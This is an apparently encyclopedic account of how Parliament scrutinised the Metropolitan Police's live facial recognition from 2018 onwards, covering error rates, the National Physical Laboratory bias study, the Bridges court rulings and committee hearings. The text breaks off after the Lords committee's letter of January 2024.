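# Parliamentary scrutiny of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition, 2018 to 2026

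## How live facial recognition works and what Parliament can do about it

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), which polices Greater London apart from the City of London, began trialling it in 2016 and made it a regular part of its work in January 2020. No Act of Parliament mentions the technology, so the Met relies on general policing powers and on laws about data, human rights and equality. Parliamentary committees and successive governments have mainly disagreed about whether those laws and powers are enough. Committees have repeatedly asked for a halt or for new law, while governments replied for years that existing law was sufficient.

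### A deployment, step by step

The Met's current rules date from 11 September 2024. Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), described them in detail in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a legal challenge that the Met won.

Officers who want to use LFR must first show that the operation serves a permitted purpose. One such purpose is policing a "hotspot", where crime is high or where officers expect to find missing people. A crime hotspot is about 300 to 500 metres across and ranks in the top quarter of its local command area, either for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. Officers may also use LFR to protect critical infrastructure or a public event under threat, as at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, or to find a particular person whom intelligence places at a location. An authorising officer must then judge the deployment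 proportionate. The College of Policing's national guidance, *Live facial recognition*, reserves that decision for superintendents and above, except in urgent cases.

The purpose of a deployment determines who is on the watchlist, the set of facial images against which the software compares passing faces. Many of these images are custody photographs. For a crime hotspot, the list may include people the local command suspects of the kinds of offence common there, people suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under certain court orders. The qualifying offences range from terrorism and firearms offences to theft, fraud and immigration offences. Some people on the list are not liable to arrest on sight, such as a registered sex offender who is included so that officers can check whether he is keeping to his conditions.

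The software turns each watchlist photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the features of the face. During a deployment, a camera on a van or lamppost films a stretch of pavement, and signs nearby warn the public. The software makes a template of each face it detects, compares it with every template on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score exceeds a preset threshold, the system alerts officers nearby, who look at the two images and decide whether to approach the person. They can make an arrest only under their ordinary powers.

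If there is no alert, the system deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs their face on the operator's screen. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the camera footage within 31 days.

The officer's judgement is the main protection against a wrong match, but it does not always prevent a wrongly matched person from being stopped and questioned. In February 2024, under the Met's earlier rules, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, with a watchlist entry for his brother. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers who stopped him near London Bridge doubted the match. The officers still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

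### Two other uses of the same technology

After an event, police can use retrospective facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera or a phone, with stored images. Police in England and Wales run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the UK government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The Met also has its own retrospective system.

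Operator-initiated facial recognition is a phone app that lets an officer photograph someone in the street and immediately search police images for a match. The London Assembly press release *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) disclosed that the Met was starting a six-month pilot with about 100 devices while still stating on its website that it did not use the technology. Computer Weekly put the budget at about £763,000.

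With both of these tools, a person chooses which face to search. LFR has drawn most of the parliamentary attention because it processes the face of everyone who comes into range, almost all of whom are of no interest to the police.

### One year's figures, two error rates

The Met published its first annual LFR report in October 2025, covering September 2024 to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which announced the report, lists more than three million faces scanned, 962 arrests and 10 false alerts. A false alert flags someone who is not the person on the watchlist. Officers did not stop four of those ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none of the ten.

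The Met quotes a false alert rate of about 0.0003%, or one in 300,000, which is the 10 false alerts divided by three million faces.

The other way to calculate the rate is to divide the number of false alerts by the total number of alerts. The announcement doesn't give that total, but if each of the 962 arrests followed an alert, there were at least 972 alerts including the ten false ones, and at most about 1% were false. The true share was probably lower, because many correct alerts don't lead to an arrest. The South West Londoner, a local news site, reported a rate of 0.56% for 2025, based on deployment records. At that rate, ten false alerts would imply roughly 1,800 alerts.

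So the second figure is well over a thousand times the first, and both are correct. The Met's rate is the chance that the system wrongly flags a passer-by who is not on the watchlist. It will nearly always look tiny, because nearly everyone who passes is not on the list. From the share of alerts that are wrong, an officer, or a person an officer has just stopped, can judge how likely it is that the system has flagged the wrong person. That share depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist walk by. Suppose 36,000 people pass a system that wrongly flags one in 6,000, producing six false alerts. If the software performs equally well on two days but correctly spots two people on the watchlist on the first and 54 on the second, three in four alerts are wrong on the first day and one in ten on the second.

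This is why campaigners could once cite figures that seemed incompatible with the Met's. In the same deployment records, 87.5% of alerts in 2020 were false. By 2025 both rates were low, and the argument had largely moved from error rates to other issues. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group that campaigns against LFR, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Those alerts were not errors, so the objection is about who belongs on a watchlist.

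Its other objection is harder to answer. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was "not statistically significant". But even if half the faces scanned had belonged to Black people, the probability of eight or more of the ten false alerts falling on them by chance alone would be about 1 in 18. If the proportion was 30%, it would be about 1 in 600. On this simple test, the Met's reply holds only if close to half of the people scanned were Black.

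### What the threshold does

The police choose the threshold. Lowering it catches more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more people who aren't on it. The main evidence on this trade-off in the Met's software comes from a test by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The Home Office paid for the test through the Met, and *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results.

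In July and August 2022 the laboratory sent 405 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them extras from acting agencies and the rest police cadets, through the crowds at five real deployments, four in London's West End and one in Cardiff. The volunteers walked past the cameras repeatedly, and staff later ran the recorded video through the software, NEC's NeoFace V4. They put the volunteers' own photographs on the watchlist to measure how often the software recognised them. They then used a watchlist of about 178,000 custody images from the Met, split equally between Asian, Black and White men and women, to measure how often it flagged people who were not on the watchlist. Each measure used about 4,000 walks past the camera.

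No Met watchlist had reached 10,000 images at the time. The laboratory used a far larger one because a realistic list would have produced too few errors to study. Mansfield scaled the false alert rates down afterwards.

| Threshold | Listed volunteers recognised | False alerts per walk, 178,000 images | Estimate for 10,000 images | Volunteers falsely matched (Asian / Black / White) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
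| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.60, accepting poorer views of faces | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 4 / 3 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, two thirds of the people falsely matched were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). At 0.60 and above, there were too few false matches to show a significant difference, and Mansfield advised the police to keep the threshold in that range. The estimated false alert rates at 0.60 were still higher for Black people. For a 10,000-image watchlist with the ethnic make-up of the Met's arrests, the study estimated a rate of about one in 4,300 for Black men and one in 4,700 for Black women,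 compared with less than one in 10,000 for White people of either sex.

The software also missed people in some groups more often than others. At a threshold of 0.60, it recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black volunteers. The rate for Black women was 83%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). Mansfield's criteria class such a result as equitable, which is generous when the result was so close to the cut-off and the group had only 60 women.

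Age made a significant difference. The system recognised 84% of those under 21 and 93% of those over 42. This may be partly because most of the cadets came on the busiest day, when taller people hid shorter ones from the camera. Even so, the claim in the UK government factsheet that performance does not differ significantly by age is wrong, unless it refers only to false alerts.

Both sides have claimed more than these results support. Big Brother Watch (2023) took them as confirmation of "significant race and sex biases", but the study found a racial bias only at low thresholds and no significant difference between men and women. Ministers quote an 89% chance of recognising a listed person and a one in 6,000 chance of a false alert. The UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025) presents these figures as results for the settings the Met uses, but they are for a threshold of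 0.60. *London police tout success of FRT*, from the trade news site Biometric Update, gave the Met's threshold in December 2024 as 0.64. At that setting the test produced no false alerts and recognised 79% of listed volunteers, so the Met would be wrongly flagging fewer people, and missing more suspects, than the official figures suggest.

The test also cannot settle the dispute over the eight in ten false alerts that involved Black people. A trial with 4,000 walks is too small to measure an error that happens once in 300,000, and a result of zero false alerts does not show whom the rare ones will affect.

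The study had other limits. The weather was bright on all five days, and the volunteers' photographs were recent and well lit, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The study left people of mixed and other ethnic backgrounds out of its comparisons and did not examine how well officers reject false alerts. However, compressed video may have made the software look slightly worse than it is.

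### The law as it stands

Several layers of law and guidance apply to the Met's use of LFR:

- Common law, which judges have built up case by case, gives the police a general power to prevent and detect crime. The Met's authority to run the cameras comes from here.
- The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets the police photograph people they arrest and use the pictures later for policing.
- The Data Protection Act 2018 treats face templates as sensitive data. The police may process them only where law enforcement strictly requires it, and must assess the risks beforehand.
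- The Human Rights Act 1998 protects privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. Any interference must be proportionate and must follow rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary use.
- The Equality Act 2010 obliges the police to consider whether their methods discriminate, which includes checking the software for bias.
- The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, issued by ministers under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, sets general principles for public cameras.
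- The College of Policing's guidance and the Met's own published policy supply the detail.

The items near the top of this list have the most legal force but the least detail about facial recognition. The police themselves write the last item, which sets out who may go on a watchlist and where the van may park. Courts can rule against this arrangement, as the Court of Appeal did in 2020 when it found in the *Bridges* case that South Wales Police's policies left officers too much discretion.

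By December 2025 ministers maintained that LFR had a legal basis but conceded that the law had faults. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) called it a "patchwork". It said that Croydon residents who wanted to understand why LFR was in use on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's own policy, legal papers and impact assessments. Supervision is also split among the Information Commissioner, the equality regulator, the police inspectorate, the police complaints body and a commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras.

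### What committees and debates can do

Parliament could settle the argument over live facial recognition by passing an Act, but its select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs, peers or both, cannot legislate. A committee chooses a subject, invites written evidence, questions witnesses in public and publishes its conclusions, usually in a report and sometimes in a letter to a minister. It can summon police officers, officials and company executives, but it cannot compel a minister to appear. It can recommend anything, including a moratorium, which is a suspension of use until stated conditions are met, but neither the government nor the Met has to comply.

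By convention, ministers reply to a committee's report in writing within about two months, accepting or rejecting each recommendation in turn. If the committee finds this government response evasive, it can publish it, write again or call the minister back. On LFR, ministers have also been able to deflect recommendations because British police forces are operationally independent. The home secretary can propose laws and provide money, but the Commissioner of the Met decides whether to deploy the vans.

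A Westminster Hall debate is much more limited. It takes place in a room away from the main Commons chamber, often at the request of a single backbench MP, and lasts between half an hour and three hours. MPs make speeches and a minister answers at the end. They hear no witnesses and do not vote on policy; the motion is only that the House has considered the subject. The debate produces no recommendations, so the government does not have to respond in writing. MPs use it to get a minister to state the government's position on the record, where they can quote it later.

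## The Commons committee's call for a moratorium, 2018 to 2020

In May 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked for limits on live facial recognition. By then the Met had tried the software at the Notting Hill Carnival and in Whitehall on Remembrance Day. According to a Big Brother Watch survey that the committee cited, the Met's system had matched two people correctly and 102 wrongly, and had led to no arrests.

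The committee's report, published on 25 May 2018, accepted the pilots already under way, including the Met's, but opposed general deployment of facial recognition until doubts about its effectiveness and bias were fully answered. Baroness Williams of Trafford, the Home Office minister responsible for biometrics (bodily measurements, such as fingerprints, that identify a person), had told MPs that deployment was an operational decision for the police. The committee wanted ministers and Parliament to decide instead, after a debate and a vote in the Commons.

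The government published a biometrics strategy in June 2018, five years after first promising one. The strategy proposed no legislation on facial images and relied on an oversight board with no legal powers. The Home Office agreed that biometrics needed "appropriate governance and oversight arrangements" in its formal reply that September, which appears in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Biometrics strategy and forensic services* (2018).

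### The evidence of March 2019

The committee returned to the subject at a single hearing on 19 March 2019 and published the transcript as *Work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2019). No Met officer appeared, but the force sent written evidence, which the committee quoted in its July report, *The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2019). The Met said it had finished its trials on 14 February 2019 and had made eight arrests "directly from the technology", many of them for serious violence. It called LFR "only an intelligence tool", because officers still had to confirm a person's identity by ordinary means.

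The Met had deployed live facial recognition ten times, according to Biometric Update's *UK commissioners urge pause on police use of automatic facial biometrics*. The Met told the Home Office that the trials had correctly identified ten people on its watchlists, and that the eight arrests included some for rape and false imprisonment. The software and hardware had cost £240,000, or £30,000 per arrest, although the Met could use the equipment again. The Met had no record of its spending on staff, so the full cost of the arrests was unknown.

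Paul Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner, who independently oversaw police use of DNA and fingerprints, thought the police were right to run trials. He also thought critics had misread the small number of matches, because a short watchlist will produce few matches however good the software is. At the trial he watched in Romford, the Met was also testing a procedure in which officers near the camera checked each match and colleagues further down the street stopped the person.

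Wiles complained that the police tended to regard a trial as something they did before operational use, whatever the result. He wanted every trial to start with a clear statement of what it was testing and why. He said the Met's early work could have been called "slightly haphazard", but that it improved after he urged the force to be more open and to involve outside scientists. He told the MPs that this was not a sensible time to begin routine deployment, and that Parliament was the obvious body to decide whether such an intrusion was proportionate. He did not call the trials unlawful. The police could plausibly cite existing powers, and the courts would have to decide whether those powers were enough.

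Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, was worried about the trials and had opened a priority investigation into their legal basis, necessity and proportionality. Her written evidence questioned whether the trials fully complied with the Data Protection Act 2018.

Williams did not share these concerns. She said the police were "operating within their powers" and that the purpose of a trial was to see "where you have got it right and where improvements could be made". She was not personally concerned about lawfulness and took comfort from Denham's scrutiny, even though Denham was investigating because she doubted the legal basis that Williams was defending. It was reasonable to use a trial to find faults, but the Met was running its trials on members of the public, whom its officers could stop and arrest.

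Williams also argued that the rules should concern why and in what context biometrics are used, rather than each new technique. Wiles largely agreed, but thought Parliament could put such principles into law, as the Scottish Government was proposing to do. When the committee's chair, Norman Lamb, pressed the point, a Home Office official conceded that legislation might be one of the options in a review due that summer.

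### The Westminster Hall debate of 1 May 2019

Darren Jones, a Labour member of the committee, raised the argument in Westminster Hall six weeks later. Few MPs attended, because the main chamber was debating climate change at the same time. According to the official record, Hansard's *Facial Recognition and the Biometrics Strategy* (2019), Jones argued that the Acts the police relied on were passed before the technology existed or had matured. He said that every independent body that had looked at the question agreed with him, and that only the government did not.

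Kate Green, another Labour MP, described a Greater Manchester Police pilot of LFR at the Trafford Centre, a shopping mall in her constituency with 30 million visitors a year. Over six months, the pilot had produced one positive identification. The force suspended it after a local newspaper revealed it. Green said that police officers had told her they needed a national framework.

Nick Hurd, the policing minister, conceded more than Williams had. He maintained that common law powers allowed the police to use LFR within the limits of human rights and data protection law, but accepted that some of the oversight arrangements were "not clear enough" (Hansard, 2019) and promised an update in the summer. When Lamb told him that many police officers wanted a clear statute, Hurd replied that the chiefs he had met had not told him so directly, and said he would ask them.

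### The committee's argument

In its report of 18 July 2019, the committee now also called for the trials to stop. Its first argument was that no dedicated law covered the technology. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 had set rules for DNA and fingerprints but not for faces. Denham, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and Microsoft had all told the committee that legislation was necessary. Lord Strasburger, who pressed Williams for a moratorium in an exchange recorded in Hansard's *Facial Recognition Technology*, said that even the head of the Met had asked for a strict legal framework. The committee concluded that a "regulatory lacuna" had called the legal basis of the trials into question, but it did not say they were illegal.

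The committee had less evidence on accuracy and bias. In 2018 it had cited American research in which software misjudged the sex of up to 35% of Black women but only 1% of White men. Judging a person's sex is a different task from finding a face on a watchlist, and the research did not test the Met's system. The findings were a good reason to test the Met's software for bias, but weak evidence of what such a test would find. Wiles had told the committee that some face-matching products were biased, that the causes were unclear and varied between products, and that well-designed trials were the way to investigate them.

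The committee had a stronger case against the quality of the trials. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, had examined the London and South Wales trials and found a lack of independent oversight. It recommended that police trials should at least meet the usual scientific and ethical standards for experiments until there was a law. Wiles had said much the same, and nobody from the Home Office had told the committee that the trials already met them.

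The last part of the argument concerned the custody photographs on the watchlists. In 2012, in a case brought by two people who had been arrested but never prosecuted, the High Court had ruled that the Met's policy on keeping custody photographs was unlawful because it did not distinguish between convicted and unconvicted people. The police went on adding such photographs to a national database and searching them with facial recognition, as the committee's predecessors complained in UK Parliament's *'Governance gap' in use of biometric data must be fixed* (2015).

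The Home Office took until February 2017 to respond to the ruling. Its response allowed unconvicted people to apply to have their photographs deleted, with a presumption that the police would agree, and forces were supposed to review the images they held after six years. Figures the Press Association obtained from 37 forces showed only 67 requests by October 2017, of which the forces had granted 34 and refused 14. Wiles told the committee that the six-year reviews had not become routine.

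Police could delete DNA and fingerprint records automatically because each record carried a number linking it to the outcome of the case. Hurd told MPs in the May debate that custody photographs sat on separate local systems and that several million of those on the national database had no such link. The Home Office had promised new software but could no longer give a date for it, and it had set aside no money for forces to do the work by hand. Big Brother Watch told the committee that the national database held 23 million custody images by 2019. The committee argued that the police had no reliable way to keep watchlists free of photographs they should have deleted. It gave no example of the Met stopping an unconvicted person because of such a photograph.

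### The conditions for ending the moratorium

The committee called on the government to impose a moratorium on the current use of facial recognition. It said no further trials should take place until a legislative framework had been introduced and the authorities had established guidance on trial protocols and "an oversight and evaluation system". It also repeated that the police should not deploy the technology until concerns over effectiveness and bias "have been fully resolved".

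Under these conditions, legislation and scientific rules would come first, then properly designed trials, and deployment only if the trials resolved the remaining concerns. This last condition was weak because the committee did not say what error rate would be acceptable or who would decide that the concerns were resolved. The call to stop further trials also came too late to affect the Met's, which had ended five months earlier. The main question for London was whether the force could now move to regular use.

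The Home Office replied that it believed a legal framework existed but did not want to pre-empt a court case then under way, according to the BBC's *MPs call for halt to police's use of live facial recognition*. A week earlier, the home secretary, Sajid Javid, had backed the police trials but acknowledged that longer-term use would require legislation.

### The University of Essex study

Independent evidence on the Met's trials appeared in the same month. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex had attended the last six of the ten deployments. They observed officers in the control room and on the street, and sat in on briefings and planning meetings.

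The system produced 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could assess. Officers judged 16 of these not credible and lost another four people in the crowd. They stopped the remaining 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and eight the right one. Fussey and Murray could confirm only eight of the 42 matches, or 19%. Newspapers reported an error rate of 81%, which is slightly unfair because it counts as errors the 20 people whom nobody identified. The 14 mistaken stops are harder to dismiss, because in each case an officer had looked at the match and thought it good enough to act on.

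The Met called the study negative and unbalanced and objected to how it measured errors. The force preferred to measure them as a share of all faces scanned, as it still does, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000.

Fussey and Murray also concluded that a court could well hold the Met's use of LFR unlawful if someone challenged it. Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee calls for halt to facial recognition trials* reported this finding alongside the committee's own doubts.

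### The High Court's ruling and the Met's launch

The first court to consider the question heard a case against South Wales Police rather than the Met. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident represented by the civil liberties group Liberty, believed the force's cameras had scanned him twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. He argued that the force had breached data protection law, equality law and his right to privacy.

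The High Court dismissed his claim on 4 September 2019. The judges accepted that scanning a face interferes with privacy, even if the police delete the data almost immediately. But they held that the common law gave the police the power to do it, and that data protection law, the national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies together controlled that power well enough. They also found the two deployments proportionate. The Home Office's *Fact sheet on live facial recognition used by police* (2019), dated the same day, compared LFR to a spotter looking for known troublemakers at a football match.

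While that judgment stood, the Met announced on 24 January 2020 that it would begin using LFR operationally. By then, Parliament had not held the vote the committee asked for in 2018, and the government had neither introduced the legislation Javid thought necessary for longer-term use nor answered the committee's report. Three days later, MPs questioned a minister in the main chamber. One MP, quoted in Hansard's *Automated Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2020), knew of no evidence that using LFR in this way was effective against crime, and asked why the police did not choose less risky measures, such as employing more officers.

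### What the Court of Appeal decided

Bridges appealed, and on 11 August 2020 he won on three of his five grounds. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had left too much to the discretion of individual officers, had assessed the privacy risks on the mistaken assumption that it was not infringing anyone's rights, and had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

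The ruling on discretion matters most for the dispute in Parliament. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may interfere with someone's privacy only "in accordance with the law". Besides Acts of Parliament, this "law" can include common law powers, official codes and a force's published policies, provided people can find them and they restrain officers sufficiently. South Wales Police's rules did not adequately limit who could go on a watchlist or where officers could set up the cameras. The force could correct both faults by rewriting its policies, so the court did not need to require a new Act. It also left in place the High Court's view that the police had a common law power to use LFR, and rejected Bridges's argument that the intrusion on him had been disproportionate.

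South Wales Police then amended its policies, and the College of Policing later issued national guidance, according to Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition*. The same law applied in London, so the Met's policies had to meet the same standard, although the judgment was not about the Met.

### The government's reply

The government responded to the committee on 19 March 2021. Parliament now lists the response, with that date, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2021). It had taken 20 months instead of the customary two, which a member of the committee called "unconscionably long" in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Biometrics Commissioner and Forensic Science Regulator* (2022). By the time the government responded, the Met had been free to use LFR operationally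 for more than a year.

Ministers rejected the moratorium. They described the existing legal framework as strong and suggested that the Court of Appeal had largely agreed, according to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium*. They also cited the eight arrests from the Met's trials as evidence of the technology's value.

Their reading of the judgment was partly right. The court accepted that existing powers could support LFR, but it also found that the rules governing a real deployment were inadequate. The committee had been making a similar point when Williams told it that she had no concerns about lawfulness. The court decided only what the police must do to stay within the law. The committee, like Wiles, wanted Parliament to decide whether the police should be scanning crowds at all, and on what terms.

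The government's main change after the case was to revise the national surveillance camera code, following a short consultation in summer 2021. On 2 February 2022, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked the House of Lords to regret the new version. He stated in his motion that the code was not "a legitimate legal or ethical framework" for police use of facial recognition (Hansard, 2022).

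## The Lords committee's report and letter, 2021 to 2024

Eight weeks after Lord Clement-Jones's motion, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee criticised how the police were adopting new technology in general. The committee was less than a year old, and its chair, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Hamwee, admitted that its members had known little about the subject when they started. Its report *Technology rules*, published on 30 March 2022 after a ten-month inquiry, described the situation as "a new Wild West".

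The inquiry covered software that searches and analyses police data, and programs that predict where crime will happen or who will commit it. Facial recognition was the best known of the tools, according to UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022), but the committee's main proposals applied to all of them. When Hamwee presented the report to the House that November, she cited LFR and the Met's gangs matrix, a database of people the Met linked to gangs, as evidence that ethical checks must be part of using a tool. A review had apparently led to some 1,000 young Black men being removed from the matrix.

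### The proposals of 2022 and the government's answer

The government published its response on 23 June 2022 and declined to follow most of the recommendations, as Computing's *Government rejects Lords proposals on police facial recognition* reported. Peers debated the report on 28 November, and Hamwee explained how the five main proposals would work, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Rules* (2022).

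The committee wanted an Act of Parliament setting out general principles for the safe and ethical use of these tools. Ministers would add minimum standards in regulations, which they can change without a new Act, and guidance would cover the rest. The government replied that there was already "a comprehensive network of checks and balances", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords question legality of police facial recognition*. The government and others had also told the committee that people could always go to court. Hamwee answered that going to court takes determination and money, and that a judgment on one case is not a systematic evaluation. She had a point about LFR, since by then the courts had examined two deployments by South Wales Police and none by the Met.

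The second proposal was a single national body, independent of government, with a statutory basis and its own budget. The committee had counted 30 bodies and programmes with some role in the field, and wanted one place where the police could find all the relevant law and guidance. Baroness Primarolo, a Labour member, compared the proposed body to the organisations that assess medicines for the health service and regulate embryology. The government rejected the idea. A minister had told the committee that Parliament was the national ethics body, but Hamwee took this to be an offhand remark.

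Minimum scientific standards would cover a tool's reliability, accuracy and performance in the setting where the police use it. The 43 forces in England and Wales could then choose among certified products, but would still have to judge whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate. The committee hoped this would answer the objection that regulation stifles innovation and interferes with forces' independence. Those who objected relied on elected police and crime commissioners to keep forces within human rights law, a job the mayor's office does in London. Lord Hunt of Wirral, a Conservative member, thought the commissioners lacked the expertise to do this, and that low turnout at some of their elections left them without the authority. Primarolo asked the minister whether forces should have to get independent evidence that software was not unacceptably biased before they used it.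 The Met had begun using LFR operationally almost three years earlier and was still waiting for the National Physical Laboratory's results.

The fourth proposal concerned the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish descriptions of the algorithms they use. The committee wanted entries to be compulsory for every advanced algorithm used to apply the law to individuals, with a central body to review them and impose penalties, but publishing entries remained voluntary for the police.

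The duty of candour was the committee's least developed idea. The term comes from the health service, where providers must tell patients when something has gone wrong with their care. The committee asked the government only to consider how much candour to require of police forces about new technology, and did not say what forces would have to disclose.

Hamwee wrote to the home secretary that the committee was "disheartened" by the response. In the November debate, Lord Sharpe of Epsom, replying for the Home Office, called the report "thoughtful and insightful", but the government did not change its position.

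The Home Office preferred to rely on the College of Policing's national guidance on LFR, published eight days before the committee's report. A minister welcomed the guidance in the Lords on 4 April 2022 (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Clement-Jones objected that it gave the police "carte blanche" and could put innocent victims and witnesses on watchlists, and asked whether it was time for a moratorium.

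### MPs question the Met, May 2023

The Commons committee that had called for a moratorium in 2019, since renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, returned to LFR during an inquiry into AI. On 24 May 2023 it questioned Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, and Tony Mansfield, who had led the laboratory's test. The transcript is *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

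Chiswick said the watchlist for the King's coronation that month had included "fixated individuals" who the police believed might do harm there. The system had produced two correct matches at the coronation and no false ones.

The chair, Greg Clark, asked whether the Met could link a watchlist to cameras across the capital. Chiswick thought this was probably technically possible, but said the law required a specific case for each location. She described that law as mainly common law, with "a patchwork of other legislation underneath it". The Home Office also used the word "patchwork" in its consultation two and a half years later.

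Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, told Chiswick that 81% of the people LFR flagged were innocent, a figure that matches the one newspapers had drawn from the Essex study of the Met's early trials. Chiswick did not recognise the figure and replied that the last six deployments had produced no false alerts. Butler also described a man whom officers had wrongly stopped near Oxford Circus in January 2022 and subjected to further biometric checks even after he showed identification. Chiswick did not have the details.

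Butler also asked for the ethnic and sex breakdown of the watchlists, which the Met did not have. Chiswick said the Met chose crime types rather than individuals, would never compile a list dominated by one group, and had no policing purpose for keeping the data. Butler asked how the Met could know this without measuring it. The Met deleted each list after use, but it could have recorded the totals first. The make-up of a list affects which passers-by the software is likely to mistake for someone on it. Without those totals, neither the Met nor Parliament could check Chiswick's assurance.

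### The Met before the Lords committee, December 2023

The Lords committee held one hearing on LFR, on 12 December 2023, shortly before several of its members were due to leave. Hamwee called the inquiry "too short for the subject". According to the committee's transcript, the witnesses were Chiswick, a senior South Wales officer, an executive from the software supplier NEC, and Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at the University of Birmingham. No minister, regulator or campaign group appeared.

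Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of Liberty, asked where the Met got its power to use LFR. She pointed out that the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act limit what the police can do and give them no powers. Chiswick agreed that no legislation specifically authorised LFR, but said both *Bridges* judgments had found the common law sufficient. Only the first had. In the second, the Court of Appeal did not decide the point, because by then both sides accepted that South Wales Police had the power.

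Chiswick used a deployment in Croydon the previous Thursday to show why the technology was necessary there. She said the area had that year's highest murder rate and the most knife crime. The Met's watchlist included people wanted for violence and other serious offences, and people wanted on court warrants. Officers made seven arrests, for reasons ranging from suspected rape and burglary to failing to appear in court over a traffic offence. Chiswick said the police would not otherwise have found these people, because an officer might see 100 photographs at a morning briefing and could not remember them all.

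She said LFR had led to 26 significant arrests and two false alerts over 19 deployments. The Met scanned about 300,000 faces in 2023, according to Rowe's *Peer queries live facial technology*. If the figures cover the same deployments, it scanned roughly 11,500 faces for each arrest. Ministers sometimes overstated the results. Chris Philp, the policing minister, told MPs that two Croydon deployments that December had produced 17 alerts, all correct and all leading to arrest. He corrected this in *Minister Philp to Jess Phillips MP Criminal Justice Bill* to 30 alerts, one of them false, and 15 arrests.

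Yeung questioned whether the software helped the police to catch people they had good reason to look for, though she did not dispute that it was improving. She argued that an alert alone does not give an officer reasonable suspicion, and the South Wales officer agreed that it is not enough for an arrest. She said the Met had scanned 144,000 faces in 2022 and made eight arrests, none for serious crimes. The government later rejected her claim about the seriousness of the crimes, citing people wanted over threats to kill, violence and the supply of class A drugs.

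She also asked how the Met had justified each of the 9,700 images on a single Oxford Circus watchlist. Chiswick and her South Wales colleague confirmed that their forces selected people by category, without assessing each person separately. Yeung found this deeply troubling because she believed the state must justify its use of coercive power against every individual. Chiswick replied that what counts as serious depends on the place, and that prolific shoplifting and threats to staff are serious to a shopkeeper on Oxford Street. This may be a good reason to look for shoplifters, but under such a flexible definition, a promise to concentrate on serious crime excludes very little.

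Peers asked what happens to someone the police stop by mistake. Chiswick said officers would discover the error through "a fingerprint or another check" and let the person go. Two months later, officers threatened Shaun Thompson with arrest for refusing to give his fingerprints.

The hearing also addressed the committee's 2022 proposal for a compulsory register. Lord Filkin asked several times whether the two forces had completed entries under the transparency standard before he got a direct answer. Neither had, although both said they met its requirements. Chiswick offered to register and to raise the matter with other forces that week. She said she wanted oversight by "a body with teeth".

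Filkin then asked about linking cameras to search all of London at once. Yeung said this was already technically possible and would allow real-time surveillance of a whole country. Chiswick thought it impractical, since most existing cameras are too high to capture faces well and an officer would have to be nearby to respond to each alert. She added that the police would still have to show that such a search was necessary and proportionate. Better cameras could remove her practical objections, leaving only the legal one.

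### The letter of January 2024

Hamwee sent the committee's conclusions to James Cleverly, the home secretary, in a letter dated 26 January 2024 and published the next day. The committee accepted that LFR could be a valuable way to catch criminals but was "deeply concerned" that its use was expanding without proper scrutiny. It found no clear legal foundation, no rigorous standards or system of regulation, and no consistency in training. It also warned that the police might soon be able to link cameras and scan the population of Greater London, with nothing in place to regulate this. In an accompanying statement, Hamwee called the UK "an outlier as a democratic state", a phrase Yeung had used at the hearing.

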